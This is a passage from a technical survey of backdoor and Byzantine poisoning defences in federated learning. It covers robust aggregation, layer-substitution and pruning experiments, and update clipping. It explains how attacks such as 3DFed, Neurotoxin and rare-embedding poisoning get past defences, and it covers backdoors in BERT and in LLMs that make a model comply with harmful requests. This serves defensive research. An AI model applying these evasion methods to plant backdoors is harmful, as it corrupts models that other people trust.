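Heterogeneity also limits what any algorithm can guarantee, as Gaucher, Dieuleveut and Hendrikx (2026), in *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness*, explain. They measure heterogeneity by two numbers. $G^2$ is the part of the average squared difference between honest clients' gradients and their mean that remains at the best model, and $B^2$ describes how much the difference grows away from it. A gradient is the slope that training follows, and it is zero at the best model. An earlier theorem that they restate says that, with $f$ malicious clients among $n$, every algorithm has some case in which it ends at a model where the gradient of the honest clients' average error satisfies

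$$\lVert \nabla \mathcal{L} \rVert^2 \geq \frac{G^2}{4} \cdot \frac{f}{n - (2 + B^2) f}$$

With four attackers among 20 clients and $B = 0$, the floor is $G^2/12$. When $B^2 = 3$, the denominator is zero and no guarantee against four attackers is possible. The proof uses functions of a single variable, so this limit would hold even for a model with one parameter. *On the Byzantine Fault Tolerance of signSGD with Majority Vote* (2025), which studies a method where clients send only the sign of each change, also describes the known guarantees as depending on both heterogeneity and dimension.

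### Where the square root of d comes from

Researchers call a client Byzantine if it may send anything, and they have designed many rules to replace the plain average when some clients are Byzantine. They want these rules to have a small bias, which is the distance between a rule's result and the average of the honest updates.

The simplest rules treat each coordinate separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the middle value, and the trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest values before averaging. Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena (2023), in *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, explain why these rules weaken as models grow. In any one coordinate, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of malicious clients can move the result by roughly $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the honest spread $\sigma$. That is little, but the attackers can do it in all $d$ coordinates at once, and by Pythagoras's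 theorem the total is

$$\sqrt{d \cdot \left(\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\sigma\right)^2} = \sqrt{\varepsilon d}\;\sigma$$

For 11 million parameters, $\sqrt{d}$ is 3,317, so an error of $0.1s$ in every coordinate adds up to a length of $332s$. That is longer than the entire malicious shift in the example ($315s$). The error in the final model can also grow with $\sqrt{d}$. For one rule based on the geometric median, *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (Zhao and Wan, 2023) gives an error of order $\sqrt{qd/N}$, where $q$ is the number of attackers and $N$ is the total number of training examples.

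Other rules judge an update by its total distance from the rest. Krum chooses the update closest to its nearest neighbours, and the geometric median is the point with the smallest summed distance to all updates. These rules can miss a large change in a few coordinates. Honest updates in the example lie about $3{,}317s$ from their mean, so a rule must tolerate that distance. An update that concentrated all of it in the same 11,000 coordinates could move each by $32s$. The change would be obvious to anyone who looked at those coordinates, but the update's total distance would be normal.

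Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Phocas*, made this criticism of distance-based rules and proposed coordinate-wise trimming, which takes little more computation than plain averaging. Their guarantee has no explicit $d$, but it bounds the squared error by a multiple of the total variance over all coordinates, which is $d s^2$ in the example. If the rule trims four values at each end to protect against four attackers in 20, the multiple is 1.11, which permits an error of about $3{,}500s$. Four copies of the example's attack would move even the plain average by only $63s$, so the guarantee is far too loose to show whether trimming stops an attack this small.

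### Rules that check every direction

A second family of rules avoids the factor $\sqrt{d}$ by measuring how much the updates vary along every possible direction, including those that combine many coordinates. To move the average by a distance $\delta$ in some direction, a fraction $\varepsilon$ of clients must lie about $\delta/\varepsilon$ out in that direction. This adds about $\varepsilon(\delta/\varepsilon)^2 = \delta^2/\varepsilon$ to the variance there. If the server allows no direction a variance above $c\sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is now the largest honest variance in any direction and $c$ is a constant, then

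$$\delta \lesssim \sqrt{c\,\varepsilon}\;\sigma$$

and $d$ has disappeared. In practice, the server finds the direction of maximum variance, reduces the weight of the updates furthest out along it, and repeats until the variance is acceptable.

Finding that direction is the slow step. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that an exact calculation for 10,000 dimensions takes 150 seconds on one processor core. The time grows with the cube of the dimension, so 11 million dimensions would take more than 6,000 years. The table combines their comparison with a later one from *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator* (Lee, Kolluri and colleagues, 2025). It omits constant and logarithmic factors, and $n$ is the number of updates.

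| Rule | Bias grows with $\sqrt{d}$ | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median, trimmed mean | Yes | $nd$ |
| Geometric median | Yes | $nd$ |
| Filtering | No | $\varepsilon n d^3$ |
| No-Regret | No | $(n + d^3)d$ |
| Sum of squares | No | Polynomial, but impractical above about 10 dimensions |
| Tukey median | No | NP-hard in $d$ |
| RandEigen (2025) | No | $nd$ |

Choudhary and colleagues also proved a theorem about whether this computing time is avoidable. It applies to sets where the honest vectors form a round Gaussian cloud and the corrupted ones lie along two perpendicular directions at about the same distance from the centre. If a rule with dimension-independent bias takes time $T$ on such a set, one can use it to find the direction of maximum variance, approximately and with high probability, in time $T$ plus roughly $nd$. In the proof, they subtract the robust average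 from the plain one. The difference points towards the corrupted vectors, and two perpendicular vectors among these determine the direction of maximum variance.

The theorem relates the two problems but doesn't prove that either is slow to solve. RandEigen, introduced by Lee and colleagues in 2025, uses a fast randomised method to approximate the direction. It was about 15 times faster than earlier filtering at 1,000 dimensions and more than 300 times faster above 8,000. It also needs no advance estimate of how much honest updates vary, because it stops when further filtering makes little difference.

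Computing time was probably never the main obstacle for federated learning. Choudhary and colleagues note that approximate methods need about $n^2d$ operations. With 20 clients and 11 million parameters, that is 4.4 billion operations, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds.

Gaucher and colleagues describe how to replace total variance in the guarantees with the largest variance in any single direction, which can improve the bound by a factor of up to $\sqrt{d}$. The full gain requires honest updates to vary equally in all directions, which is impossible with so few clients. Sixteen honest updates can differ from their mean in at most 15 independent directions, so one direction must hold at least a fifteenth of the total variance. The bound on the distance can therefore improve by a factor of at most $\sqrt{15}$, or about 3.9, however many parameters the model has. It improves even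 less if most of the variation lies in a few directions, as the cosines measured by Wan and colleagues suggest.

In the example, the largest variance among 16 honest clients is about $690{,}000s^2$, even with independent noise. If a fifth of clients are malicious, an error bound of $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ times the square root of that variance is about $370s$, ignoring constant factors. This is nearly six times as far as the attackers would move a plain average. A rule may do better in practice than its guarantee, but the guarantee doesn't rule out the backdoor.

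Lee and colleagues acknowledge that an attack might succeed through a series of small steps, because their rule only limits how far attackers can push the average in one step. They also argue for filtering because many attacks produce unusually large gradients, but this was not true of the 3DFed updates in the MARS paper. Their proof assumes that fewer than one in 12 clients is malicious, which allows at most one in a round of 20, although they report that the rule still worked in experiments where a fifth of clients were malicious.

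### How dimension favours the poisoner

Hoang (2024), in *The poison of dimensionality*, proved that a larger model can give attackers complete control despite a robust averaging rule. The theorem covers linear and logistic regression, trained on $H$ honest and $P$ poisoned examples. The server combines the gradients of single examples by their geometric median, or by clipping each to a maximum length before averaging. If honest inputs point in all directions equally often and the number of parameters $D$ satisfies

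$$D \geq 169\,\frac{H^2}{P^2}$$

then, with high probability, the attackers can turn any model they like into a stationary point, where training stops if it arrives there.

Random directions in a large space are nearly perpendicular, so an honest example's gradient points almost at a right angle to the direction in which the model should move, and to the other honest gradients. After each gradient is scaled to length 1, its expected value has a length of at most $12/\sqrt{D}$, so $H$ honest examples together pull with a strength of about $12H/\sqrt{D}$. Poisoned gradients can all point the same way and pull with strength $P$. The attackers win when $P$ is larger than the honest pull, which happens when $D$ exceeds $144H^2/P^2$. The published constant leaves a margin for random fluctuations.

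If 1% of the data is poisoned, the condition is met at about 1.7 million parameters. However, the theorem also requires a very large honest dataset, about 150 billion examples at that size. A variant for smaller datasets has such large constants that, with a million honest examples and 11 million parameters, it would require nearly three million poisoned ones. The result is therefore useful for showing how the attackers' advantage grows with dimension, but the exact threshold is of little use for a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10. The result also assumes that attackers choose the inputs themselves. Hoang argues that changing only the labels is weaker by a factor of $\sqrt{D}$.

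### Looking at fewer dimensions

If high dimension helps the attacker, the server can compare the updates in a smaller space. *Dimensionality Reduction for Robust Federated Learning* (2026) does this with a random projection, which replaces each update with a much shorter list of random combinations of its coordinates. The projection approximately preserves the relative distances between updates, by the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. The server computes a weight for each client in the smaller space, then applies those weights to the full updates.

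Random projection saves computation, but it cannot expose an attacker who is undetectable from the full distances, and it may hide one who is detectable from them. In the example, the squared distance between the attacker and an honest client is 0.45% larger than between two honest clients. Projecting to 1,000 random dimensions typically changes squared distances by about 4.5%, ten times that difference.

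Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the directions in which the clients differ most. *FedAMM* (Gai, Wang and colleagues) applies it before grouping clients, because in high dimensions most pairs of points are about equally far apart and distances stop being informative. This explanation is incomplete because, when noise is independent, near-equal distances between honest clients make a small deviation easier to see, as the example showed. PCA helps if it removes variation unrelated to the attack and keeps the direction in which the attackers differ.

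PCA keeps the direction of the malicious shift only when the attack is among the largest differences between clients. Two honest updates of the example's length with a cosine of 0.5 have a common part with a squared length of 5.5 million $s^2$, compared with $99{,}000s^2$ for the malicious shift. PCA would keep the honest pattern and could easily discard the attack. The malicious update would then look more like the honest ones in the reduced space than in the full one.

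Wan and colleagues tested RFLBAT, a defence that applies PCA to client updates and then looks for outliers, on three image datasets. It caught 90–100% of malicious clients under two attacks, one of which amplifies its updates, but none under a third attack, 3DFed. In a two-dimensional PCA plot of the 3DFed round, the malicious updates were mixed in with the honest ones.

Zhao and Wan use the high-variance directions differently. Their server removes suspicious updates, then finds a small subspace where the remaining updates still vary too much to trust. It estimates the average inside that subspace from its own small clean dataset and uses the clients' updates everywhere else. The method works even if most clients are malicious, but the attackers must not know the clean data. It also protects only against changes large enough to cause unusual variance.

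Hoang reduces the dimension of the model itself, so that attackers have fewer parameters to manipulate. In experiments with linear classifiers on synthetic data and on two sets of small greyscale images, poisoned data had less influence on smaller models, but those models were also less able to represent the patterns in the honest data.

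## Experiments that swap or remove parts of a model to see where the backdoor sits

Researchers can find which parameters carry a backdoor by changing part of a model and checking whether the trigger still works, whereas comparing updates can only show which parameters look unusual. They either swap layers between a clean and a backdoored copy of the model or delete neurons. Using both methods, they have found backdoors concentrated in a small part of a network, though often using information that a federated server lacks.

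### Swapping one layer at a time

Zhuang, Yu and colleagues (2023) introduced layer substitution analysis in *Backdoor Federated Learning by Poisoning Backdoor-Critical Layers*. They train the current shared model on clean data until it stops improving, which gives a clean model $w_c$. They then train $w_c$ further on images with triggers to get a backdoored model $w_b$. The two models have the same structure, so any layer of one can replace the corresponding layer of the other.

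In the first pass, they copy one clean layer at a time into the backdoored model and record the fall in attack success rate:

$$\Delta_l = \mathrm{ASR}(w_b) - \mathrm{ASR}(w_b \text{ with layer } l \text{ from } w_c)$$

They sort the layers from the largest fall to the smallest. In the second pass, they copy backdoored layers into the clean model in that order, keeping each one, until its attack success rate reaches a fraction $\tau$ of the backdoored model's. They set $\tau$ to 0.95 and call the copied layers backdoor-critical.

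The clearest result comes from a small network that classifies greyscale pictures of clothes. It has two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected ones, in which every neuron receives all the previous layer's outputs. Replacing the first fully connected layer of the backdoored model with a clean copy disabled the backdoor, while replacing any other layer made little difference. Inserting the backdoored version of that layer into the clean model was largely enough to make the trigger work, but inserting all the other backdoored layers together was not.

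However, the layer sizes that Zhuang and colleagues list imply that that layer contains well over a million weights, at least 98% of the network's total, so knowing that the backdoor is there rules out at most 2% of the parameters.

### Larger networks and other triggers

Zhuang and colleagues also found small sets of critical layers in ResNet-18 and VGG-19, an older image network with 19 layers. Critical layers tended to be near the output, where a network combines simple features such as edges into whole objects.

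For ResNet-18, they count each block of weights as a separate layer, which gives 41 instead of the usual 18. The number of critical layers depended on the trigger:

| Trigger | Critical layers in ResNet-18 |
|---|---|
| Fixed pattern added to the image | 9% (about 4) |
| Pattern that varies between images | 41% (17) |
| Photo filter applied to the whole image | 7% (3) |

The final layer was critical for all three fixed patterns tested, but not for the photo filter. The number of critical layers ranged from four to ten depending on the training settings, and was highest when training used small steps and ran for a long time. The final layer was not critical in BERT or DistilBERT, two language models trained to classify film reviews.

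A second experiment tested whether the critical layers matter during federated training. Malicious clients changed either those layers or the same number of randomly chosen non-critical ones, and the server used FLAME to filter updates. In VGG-19, attack success was 84% with critical layers and 3% with non-critical ones. In ResNet-18, the rates were 90% and 46%, so layers that the analysis had classed as non-critical could still carry a fairly effective backdoor. Filtering cannot explain these differences, because FLAME accepted at least 98.5% of the malicious updates whichever layers the clients changed.

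Zhuang and colleagues used the analysis to build an attack that concentrates on critical layers, and it got past most of the defences they tested.

In *Exploiting Layer-Specific Vulnerabilities to Backdoor Attack in Federated Learning*, Foroughi, Rastegar and colleagues (2026) applied layer substitution to the same three networks. They noted that copying backdoored layers into a clean model often lowers both main-task accuracy and attack success, because each layer depends on the outputs of the layers before it. Attack success may therefore be low after a swap because the layers no longer work together, even if the copied layers carry the backdoor. Recording main-task accuracy after every swap would help to identify these cases. The list of critical layers also depends on the threshold $\tau$, which Foroughi and colleagues set to 0.8. This lets the search stop earlier than a threshold of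 0.95 does.

### Necessary and sufficient layers

The two passes answer different questions. Putting a clean layer into the backdoored model tests whether the backdoor needs that layer, and putting backdoored layers into the clean model tests whether they are enough to produce it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), a guide to similar experiments that swap neurons' outputs instead of weights, uses two simple cases to show how the answers can differ. Applied to two layers, A and B, they look like this:

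| How A and B carry the backdoor | Clean A in the backdoored model | Backdoored A in the clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Both are needed | Backdoor disappears | Nothing happens |
| Either is enough | Backdoor remains | Backdoor appears |

*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) shows that testing parts one at a time can go wrong when two parts, A and B, work only together. If the search tests A while B is missing, nothing changes, so it discards A as irrelevant. The search by Zhuang and colleagues avoids this mistake because its first pass finds a large fall in the backdoor's success rate when either layer is replaced, and its second pass keeps every layer it adds.

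The search has more trouble with redundant layers. Suppose either A or B is enough to carry the backdoor, and a third layer, C, has nothing to do with it. Replacing any one of the three leaves the attack working, so attack success barely falls in each case and random fluctuations decide the order. If C happens to come first and A second, the search adds C, then A, and stops. The list then includes C unnecessarily and omits B. A defender who restored C and A to their clean values would still have a backdoored model, because B would keep the trigger working.

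The search can therefore return layers that are sufficient for the backdoor but do not carry it, in the sense that restoring them would not remove it. A direct test would restore all the listed layers at once in the backdoored model, but the procedure does this only when the list contains a single layer, as in the small network.

Several sets of parameters may also produce the same behaviour. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that if changing some components changes the output, this doesn't show that only those components can produce the behaviour. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) found small networks in which several different circuits, or subsets of connected neurons, reproduced the model's behaviour perfectly. The theorem by Wang and colleagues on adversarial examples also allows for several whole layers that can each produce the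 same behaviour, when its condition holds.

Zhuang and colleagues' own results suggest redundancy in backdoors as well. Their attack still had a high success rate when they randomly left out 60% of the layers identified as critical. The attack evidently didn't need all of these layers, and different subsets of them were enough.

### Deleting neurons that clean data rarely activate

Pruning deletes neurons and, unlike layer substitution, needs no clean copy of the model. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) is based on the observation that some neurons respond to triggered images but are almost inactive on clean ones. A defender who has clean data can delete the neurons that are least active on it, on average, without knowing the trigger. In the original tests, this reduced attack success from 99% to 0% for face recognition, from 77% to 13% for speech and from 98% to 35% for traffic signs. Attack success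 fell suddenly once enough neurons had been deleted.

In federated learning, the clean data are on the clients' devices. In *Toward Cleansing Backdoored Neural Networks in Federated Learning*, Wu, Yang and colleagues therefore have the clients rank the neurons. Each client measures the average activity of every neuron in one layer and sends the server either a ranking or a list of votes for neurons to delete. The server combines these and deletes neurons until accuracy on a small validation set falls too far. Because malicious clients can also take part, the server accepts only rankings or votes, which are harder to manipulate than activity values.

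The study's best-known result is that average attack success on CIFAR-10 fell by more than 70 percentage points while accuracy fell by less than two. The network was VGG-11, and the four attackers each trained with one piece of the trigger. Pruning accounted for only part of the improvement:

| Stage | Attack success | Main-task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before the defence | 87.6% | 72.4% |
| After pruning | 46.6% | 71.9% |
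| After pruning and setting extreme weights to zero | 13.0% | 71.1% |
| The same, with retraining in between | 32.7% | 71.5% |

Retraining brought back some of the backdoor because the attackers also took part in it.

Attack success after pruning averaged 46.6%, but it varied widely by target class. The attackers tried to make the model label trucks as each of the other nine classes. Pruning left success at 12% or less for four of these targets and at 60% or more for the other five. When the target was "automobile", pruning had no effect.

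The pattern was even sharper on handwritten digits, where Wu and colleagues tested 18 pairs of true and false labels. Pruning by rank reduced attack success below 10% in five cases and pruning by vote did so in seven, but in all the other cases success stayed above 97%. In one model that labelled triggered nines as fours, attack success was still 100% after pruning by rank but fell to 0.5% after pruning by vote.

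Wu and colleagues attribute the failures to ordinary and backdoor behaviour sometimes depending on the same neurons. When the attackers made the model label nines as twos, the backdoor disappeared before accuracy fell, but when they made it label nines as zeros, accuracy fell first and the server stopped with the backdoor still in place. The server has no triggered images, so it cannot check whether the backdoor is gone.

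### Later tests of pruning

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space*, tested Fine-Pruning against 12 backdoor attacks on centrally trained ResNet-18 models. The defender had 5% of the training data in clean form. After Fine-Pruning, seven attacks still succeeded more than 60% of the time, and the other five succeeded less than 20% of the time.

They then pruned using knowledge of the trigger. For each neuron $k$ in layer $l$, they averaged over clean images $x$ how much the neuron's output changes when the trigger $g$ is added:

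$$\mathrm{TAC}_l^{(k)} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x \in D}\left\lVert f_l^{(k)}(x) - f_l^{(k)}(x \oplus g)\right\rVert_2$$

Xu and colleagues tried this score on ten attacks, and for each they found a cut-off that removed the backdoor and kept accuracy high. Several of these attacks had survived Fine-Pruning. The backdoors were therefore concentrated enough to delete, but looking for low activity on clean images did not locate them. Xu and colleagues note that no practical defender could calculate the score, because it requires the trigger. They also needed to see the attack success rate to choose the cut-off.

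Even this score failed against an attack that Xu and colleagues designed to spread the backdoor across many neurons. Deleting the neurons that reacted most to the trigger also reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

A backdoor that affects many layers can still be easy to remove. The survey *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025) cites WaNet, which warps images almost invisibly, as an attack that affects many layers. In the tests by Xu and colleagues, Fine-Pruning reduced WaNet's success rate from 99% to 5%. If the backdoor's signal has to pass through every layer in turn, deleting the right neurons in one layer is enough to block it.

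Pruning works less well when the trigger shares neurons with ordinary features. *Temporal Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in spiking networks, whose neurons communicate by brief pulses. The attacker altered training examples but left their labels correct, and the networks learned the trigger with neurons they already used for clean data. Deleting the least active neurons until accuracy had fallen by four percentage points made little difference to the attack's success rate. The two largest reductions, 25 and 28 points, varied so much between runs that they were probably due to chance.

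In language models, the result depended on what the backdoor does. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) deleted half of the attention heads or half of the MLP layers, the two main kinds of component in these models. They measured general ability with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing scores about 25%. For backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests, the average success rate fell from 21% to 10% or 7%. For backdoors that make its answers negative in tone, it fell from 46% to about 26%. In both cases, MMLU scores fell from about 58% to about 44%.

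The models kept a little under 60% of their general ability, measured relative to chance, and about 57% of the negative-tone backdoor, but only a third to a half of the harmful-compliance backdoor. Hughes and colleagues conclude that the harmful-compliance backdoor uses a sparser set of components. The evidence for this is limited, because that backdoor was weak to begin with and a fragile behaviour can break early even if it isn't concentrated in a few components.

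The way researchers remove a neuron can also affect the result. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) compared setting neurons' outputs to zero with replacing them with values recorded on other inputs, and the two methods gave completely conflicting results for the same neurons. Pruning sets neurons to zero, while layer substitution inserts weights from a working clean model, so the two could locate the same backdoor in different places.

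### Why a concentrated backdoor can still be hard for a server to find

To measure the fall in attack success, Zhuang and colleagues needed triggered images and a clean model that matched the backdoored one. An attacker can produce these, but a server doesn't have them. The server has the previous shared model, which may already contain the backdoor if the attack has been running for several rounds. It also has other clients' updates, but it doesn't know which are honest, and the clients' data differ.

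Suppose the server learned which layer was critical. In the earlier example, a malicious client shifted 11,000 of 11 million parameters by three standard deviations. If all 11,000 were in one of ResNet-18's last convolutional layers, which have 2.36 million weights each, the malicious update would be 2.1% longer than an honest one within that layer, compared with 0.45% longer across the whole model. Flagging every weight that moved by more than three standard deviations would still catch about 5,500 of the malicious changes, and false alarms would fall from 29,700 to about 6,300. But more than half of the flagged weights would be false alarms, and an honest client whose changes in that layer were slightly larger than usual could still look like the attacker.

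Replacing the whole layer would avoid having to identify individual weights, but it would also discard honest clients' contributions to about a fifth of the model's parameters. In the small network, it would discard almost all of their contributions.

Which layers are critical also changes during training. When Zhuang and colleagues identified them only in the first round, their attack's success rate on ResNet-18 was 37.9%, compared with about 95% when they repeated the analysis every round. A defender would probably also have to repeat the search for the backdoor during training.

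*Neurotoxin*, a 2022 attack, puts the backdoor in parameters that honest clients rarely change, so the backdoor's location also depends on the attack.

Some defences, including *FedSurrogate* (2026), try to identify critical layers from disagreements between clients' updates. Zhuang and colleagues measured how much the critical layers of ResNet-18 differed from honest clients' versions, using data split evenly among the clients. The final layer differed clearly, but the critical convolutional layers differed very little.

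## Experiments on clipping whole updates

Clipping limits how far any one client can move the model by shortening every update that exceeds a chosen length. The server can do this without knowing which weights carry a backdoor. Researchers have tested clipping against federated backdoors since 2018. Their results range from removing the backdoor with almost no loss of accuracy to a serious loss of accuracy, depending on the attack, the data and the chosen length.

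### What one scaling factor does

With a bound $C$, the server replaces each update $u$ with

$$\mathrm{clip}(u) = u \cdot \min\left(1,\; \frac{C}{\lVert u \rVert}\right)$$

An update no longer than $C$ stays as it is. A longer one shrinks to length $C$ and keeps its direction.

Suppose $C = 5$ and a malicious update has only two coordinates, 6 for the main task and 8 for the backdoor. Its length is $\sqrt{36 + 64} = 10$, so the server halves both coordinates, to 3 and 4. This removes half of the useful part and leaves the ratio between the two coordinates unchanged.

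Clipping still helps because it reduces the attacker's influence relative to the other clients. In a round of ten clients, an attacker who multiplies an update by ten cancels out the averaging and puts the whole malicious change into the model. If clipping shortens that update to its original length, only a tenth of the change enters the model.

The rule also harms honest clients whose updates are long. If a client with unusual data sends an update of length 10, the rule halves the whole update even though it contains no backdoor. A malicious update of length 4 passes unchanged. The harm to the honest client is probably more serious than the loss of useful coordinates from a malicious update, because other clients can usually supply ordinary training but may have nothing like the unusual client's data.

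A defender who knew which coordinate carried the backdoor could set the 8 to zero, keep the 6, and leave the honest client's update unchanged. Zeroing the wrong coordinate would leave 0 and 8, which removes the useful part of the update and keeps the entire backdoor. Clipping whole updates at least guarantees that no coordinate of any update exceeds 5.

### Early trials

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues reported the most favourable early result for clipping in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (2019). They used EMNIST, a set of handwritten digits from 3,383 people with about 100 images each, and 30 clients took part in each round. The attacker wanted the model to read certain people's 7s as 1s. One malicious client joined every round, knew the clipping bound, and trained an update small enough to stay within it after amplification.

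A bound of 3 stopped this attack with almost no effect on main-task accuracy. A bound of 5 did not stop it, but adding a little random noise helped, again with little effect on accuracy. Clipping had so little effect on accuracy because the attack needed longer updates than honest training did. In most rounds, 90% of honest updates were shorter than 2, so a bound of 3 left nearly all of them unchanged.

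The set-up also helped the defence. Honest clients could hold correctly labelled copies of the targeted 7s, and training on these moved the model back towards the correct label. The backdoor had to cover about 300 images in 30 people's handwriting, and Sun and colleagues found that backdoors covering more people were harder to plant.

Bagdasaryan and colleagues had already reported a worse result for next-word prediction, where the backdoor completes a chosen sentence with a chosen word. Each round had 1,000 clients, and the attackers scaled their updates to fit the bound, which they knew because the server sends it to everyone. The attack still worked when attackers made up at least 5% of the round. A bound low enough and noise high enough to stop it also greatly reduced main-task accuracy.

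Clipping was difficult partly because backdoors need updates of different lengths. Across different wordings of one backdoor sentence, the length of the malicious update ranged from 26.7 to 89.5, and the rarest trigger phrase needed the shortest update. With a bound of 15 on update length, five of the ten backdoor sentences failed, while others still worked.

*Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020) suggests that the task explains much of the difference between the two studies. It repeated the digit experiment, and a bound of 5 with a little noise reduced the backdoor's success rate to 16% with almost no loss of accuracy on the main task. On Reddit comments, however, three backdoors still had success rates of 60–70% under a bound of 10. Adding noise lowered two of these rates only to 55% and 57%, while main-task accuracy fell from 20%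 to 17%.

A bound also limits only one round's movement. If $k$ of $m$ clients are malicious and all push in the same direction, they can move the average by up to

$$\frac{kC}{m}$$

in each round. One attacker among 30 clients with a bound of 3 can move it by 0.1, which adds up to 10 over a hundred rounds if honest clients never push back. Wang and colleagues offer this kind of slow insertion as a possible reason why attacks can succeed despite a limit on length. Their attacks on rare inputs, with carefully tuned lengths, got past norm clipping and four other defences.

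The bound is especially hard to choose when a backdoor targets rare inputs. Few honest clients have such inputs, so ordinary training does little to correct the backdoor. If the server tightens the bound in response, it also shrinks any long updates from the honest clients who do have them.

A backdoor confined to a few parameters can be particularly resistant to clipping. *Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning by Rare Embeddings and Gradient Ensembling* (2022) tested an attack on language models that alters only the parameters representing a few rare words. The strictest bound that preserved performance on the main task slowed the backdoor slightly but barely changed its final success rate. Tighter bounds weakened both the backdoor and main-task performance, which is consistent with the two-coordinate example.

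### A comparison from 2026

*FAROS* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested clipping with added noise against three attacks. The amplified attack is meant to replace the shared model in one step. The constrained attack adds a training penalty for deviating from the shared model, and the edge-case attack uses rare inputs and limits its distance from the shared model. Each round had 20 clients with non-IID data.

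| Data and attack | Accuracy, plain averaging | Accuracy, clipping and noise | Attack success, plain averaging | Attack success, clipping and noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, amplified | 85.2% | 81.3% | 65.2% | 19.1% |
| CIFAR-10, constrained | 87.4% | 79.3% | 13.9% | 24.6% |
| CIFAR-10, edge-case | 88.2% | 72.1% | 63.7% | 15.8% |
| EMNIST, amplified | 99.1% | 98.7% | 95.7% | 9.2% |
| EMNIST, constrained | 98.6% | 98.5% | 53.2% | 51.5% |
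| EMNIST, edge-case | 99.1% | 98.7% | 88.4% | 85.0% |

On the digits, the defence lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. It stopped most of the amplified attack but had almost no effect on the two attacks that restrict their own deviation. The 2019 finding that the defence works with little loss of accuracy therefore still holds for amplified updates on an easy task.

On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by 4 to 16 points. The edge-case backdoor weakened most in the run where the model lost the most accuracy, so general damage to the model may be part of the reason. The constrained attack became more successful. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of clipping and noise, and several figures for other defences differ between the paper's text and its table, so small differences are weak evidence.

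### How clipping biases training

Clipping can change the parameters that training converges to, as well as how fast it converges. For example, a model with one parameter $w$ might be trained by ten honest clients, nine with data that favour $w = 0$ and one with data that favour $w = 10$. Each client's update is its preferred value minus the current $w$. Plain averaging converges to $w = 1$, where nine updates of $-1$ balance one of $+9$.

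With a bound of 3, the tenth client's update shrinks from 9 to 3. The updates no longer balance at $w = 1$, so the model moves towards the majority until

$$9w = 3, \qquad w = \tfrac{1}{3}$$

The tenth client has lost two thirds of its influence on the final model, although no attacker took part, and more training would not restore it.

*Adaptive Gradient Clipping for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) gives a general limit on this distortion in a single round. Let $S$ be the set of honest clients, $S_c$ those with updates $x_i$ longer than $C$, and $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$ the honest averages before and after clipping. Then

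$$\lVert \bar{x} - \bar{y} \rVert^2 \leq \frac{|S_c|}{|S|^2} \sum_{i \in S_c} \left(\lVert x_i \rVert - C\right)^2$$

The bias is zero if no honest update is longer than $C$. If four of 16 honest clients have updates of length 10 and $C = 5$, the bias is largest, at 1.25, when those four updates point in the same direction, and half that when they are at right angles to one another. Clipping therefore does the most damage when several clients have the same kind of unusual data, such as patients with one rare condition.

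The bias can be mild in practice. In *Understanding Clipping for Federated Learning*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2021) found that clipped federated averaging worked surprisingly well on quite heterogeneous data, partly because clients' updates became similar in several popular network designs. Their analysis shows that the bias depends on how the updates are distributed. However, average accuracy can be good even when a small group gets poor results, since the tenth client in the example has little effect on the average.

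### Choosing the bound

A fixed bound is hard to set because honest updates get shorter as training proceeds. A bound that suits the first rounds becomes loose later, and Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that backdoors planted late in training last longest. The bounds in use also vary widely. *DOPA* (2025), for instance, tests 1.0 and 0.1, which are hard to interpret without knowing the lengths of honest updates in the same experiment.

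Many defences therefore recalculate the bound in each round. The most common choice is the median length of the updates, which stays within the range of honest lengths as long as most clients are honest. *FLAME* (Nguyen, Rieger and colleagues, 2021) compared the median with fixed bounds on network traffic from household devices. A fixed bound of 0.5 stopped the backdoor but reduced main-task accuracy to zero. A fixed bound of 10 let the backdoor's success rate reach 100% when at least 35% of the attackers' training data was poisoned. The median kept the success rate at 0% and main-task accuracy high.

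Clipping updates to their median length shortens about half of them, whether or not there is an attack. In a round of 20 clients, ten updates are longer than the median. If four clients are attackers who keep their updates below the median, all ten clipped updates come from the 16 honest clients. Clipping shortens these updates only slightly if honest lengths are similar, but it cuts an update three times the median length by two thirds.

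Bagdasaryan and colleagues rejected the median bound because, they said, it greatly lowers accuracy. But the drop they measured, from 19.3% to 16.2%, came from a different rule, which replaces the average of the updates with a median. On the same kind of word-prediction task, FLAME used a median bound and accuracy fell only 0.4 points, from 22.7% to 22.3%, so the median bound seems to lower average accuracy less than they claimed.

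In *Fedward*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023) also argue that clipping to the median length can remove most of honest clients' critical information. Their server instead counts the clients that look honest, sorts the update lengths from shortest to longest, and uses the length at that rank as the bound. If 16 of 20 clients look honest, the bound is the sixteenth length, and at most four updates exceed it.

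*A Multi-Granularity Clustering Approach for Federated Backdoor Defense with the Adam Optimizer* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents FLAC, a defence that removes suspected attackers and then calculates a clipping bound from the remaining clients' updates. For each parameter, FLAC adds three standard deviations to the mean, and it uses the norm of the resulting vector as the bound. Across eight time-series datasets under attack, clipping raised the defence's average accuracy from 61.51% to 63.15%.

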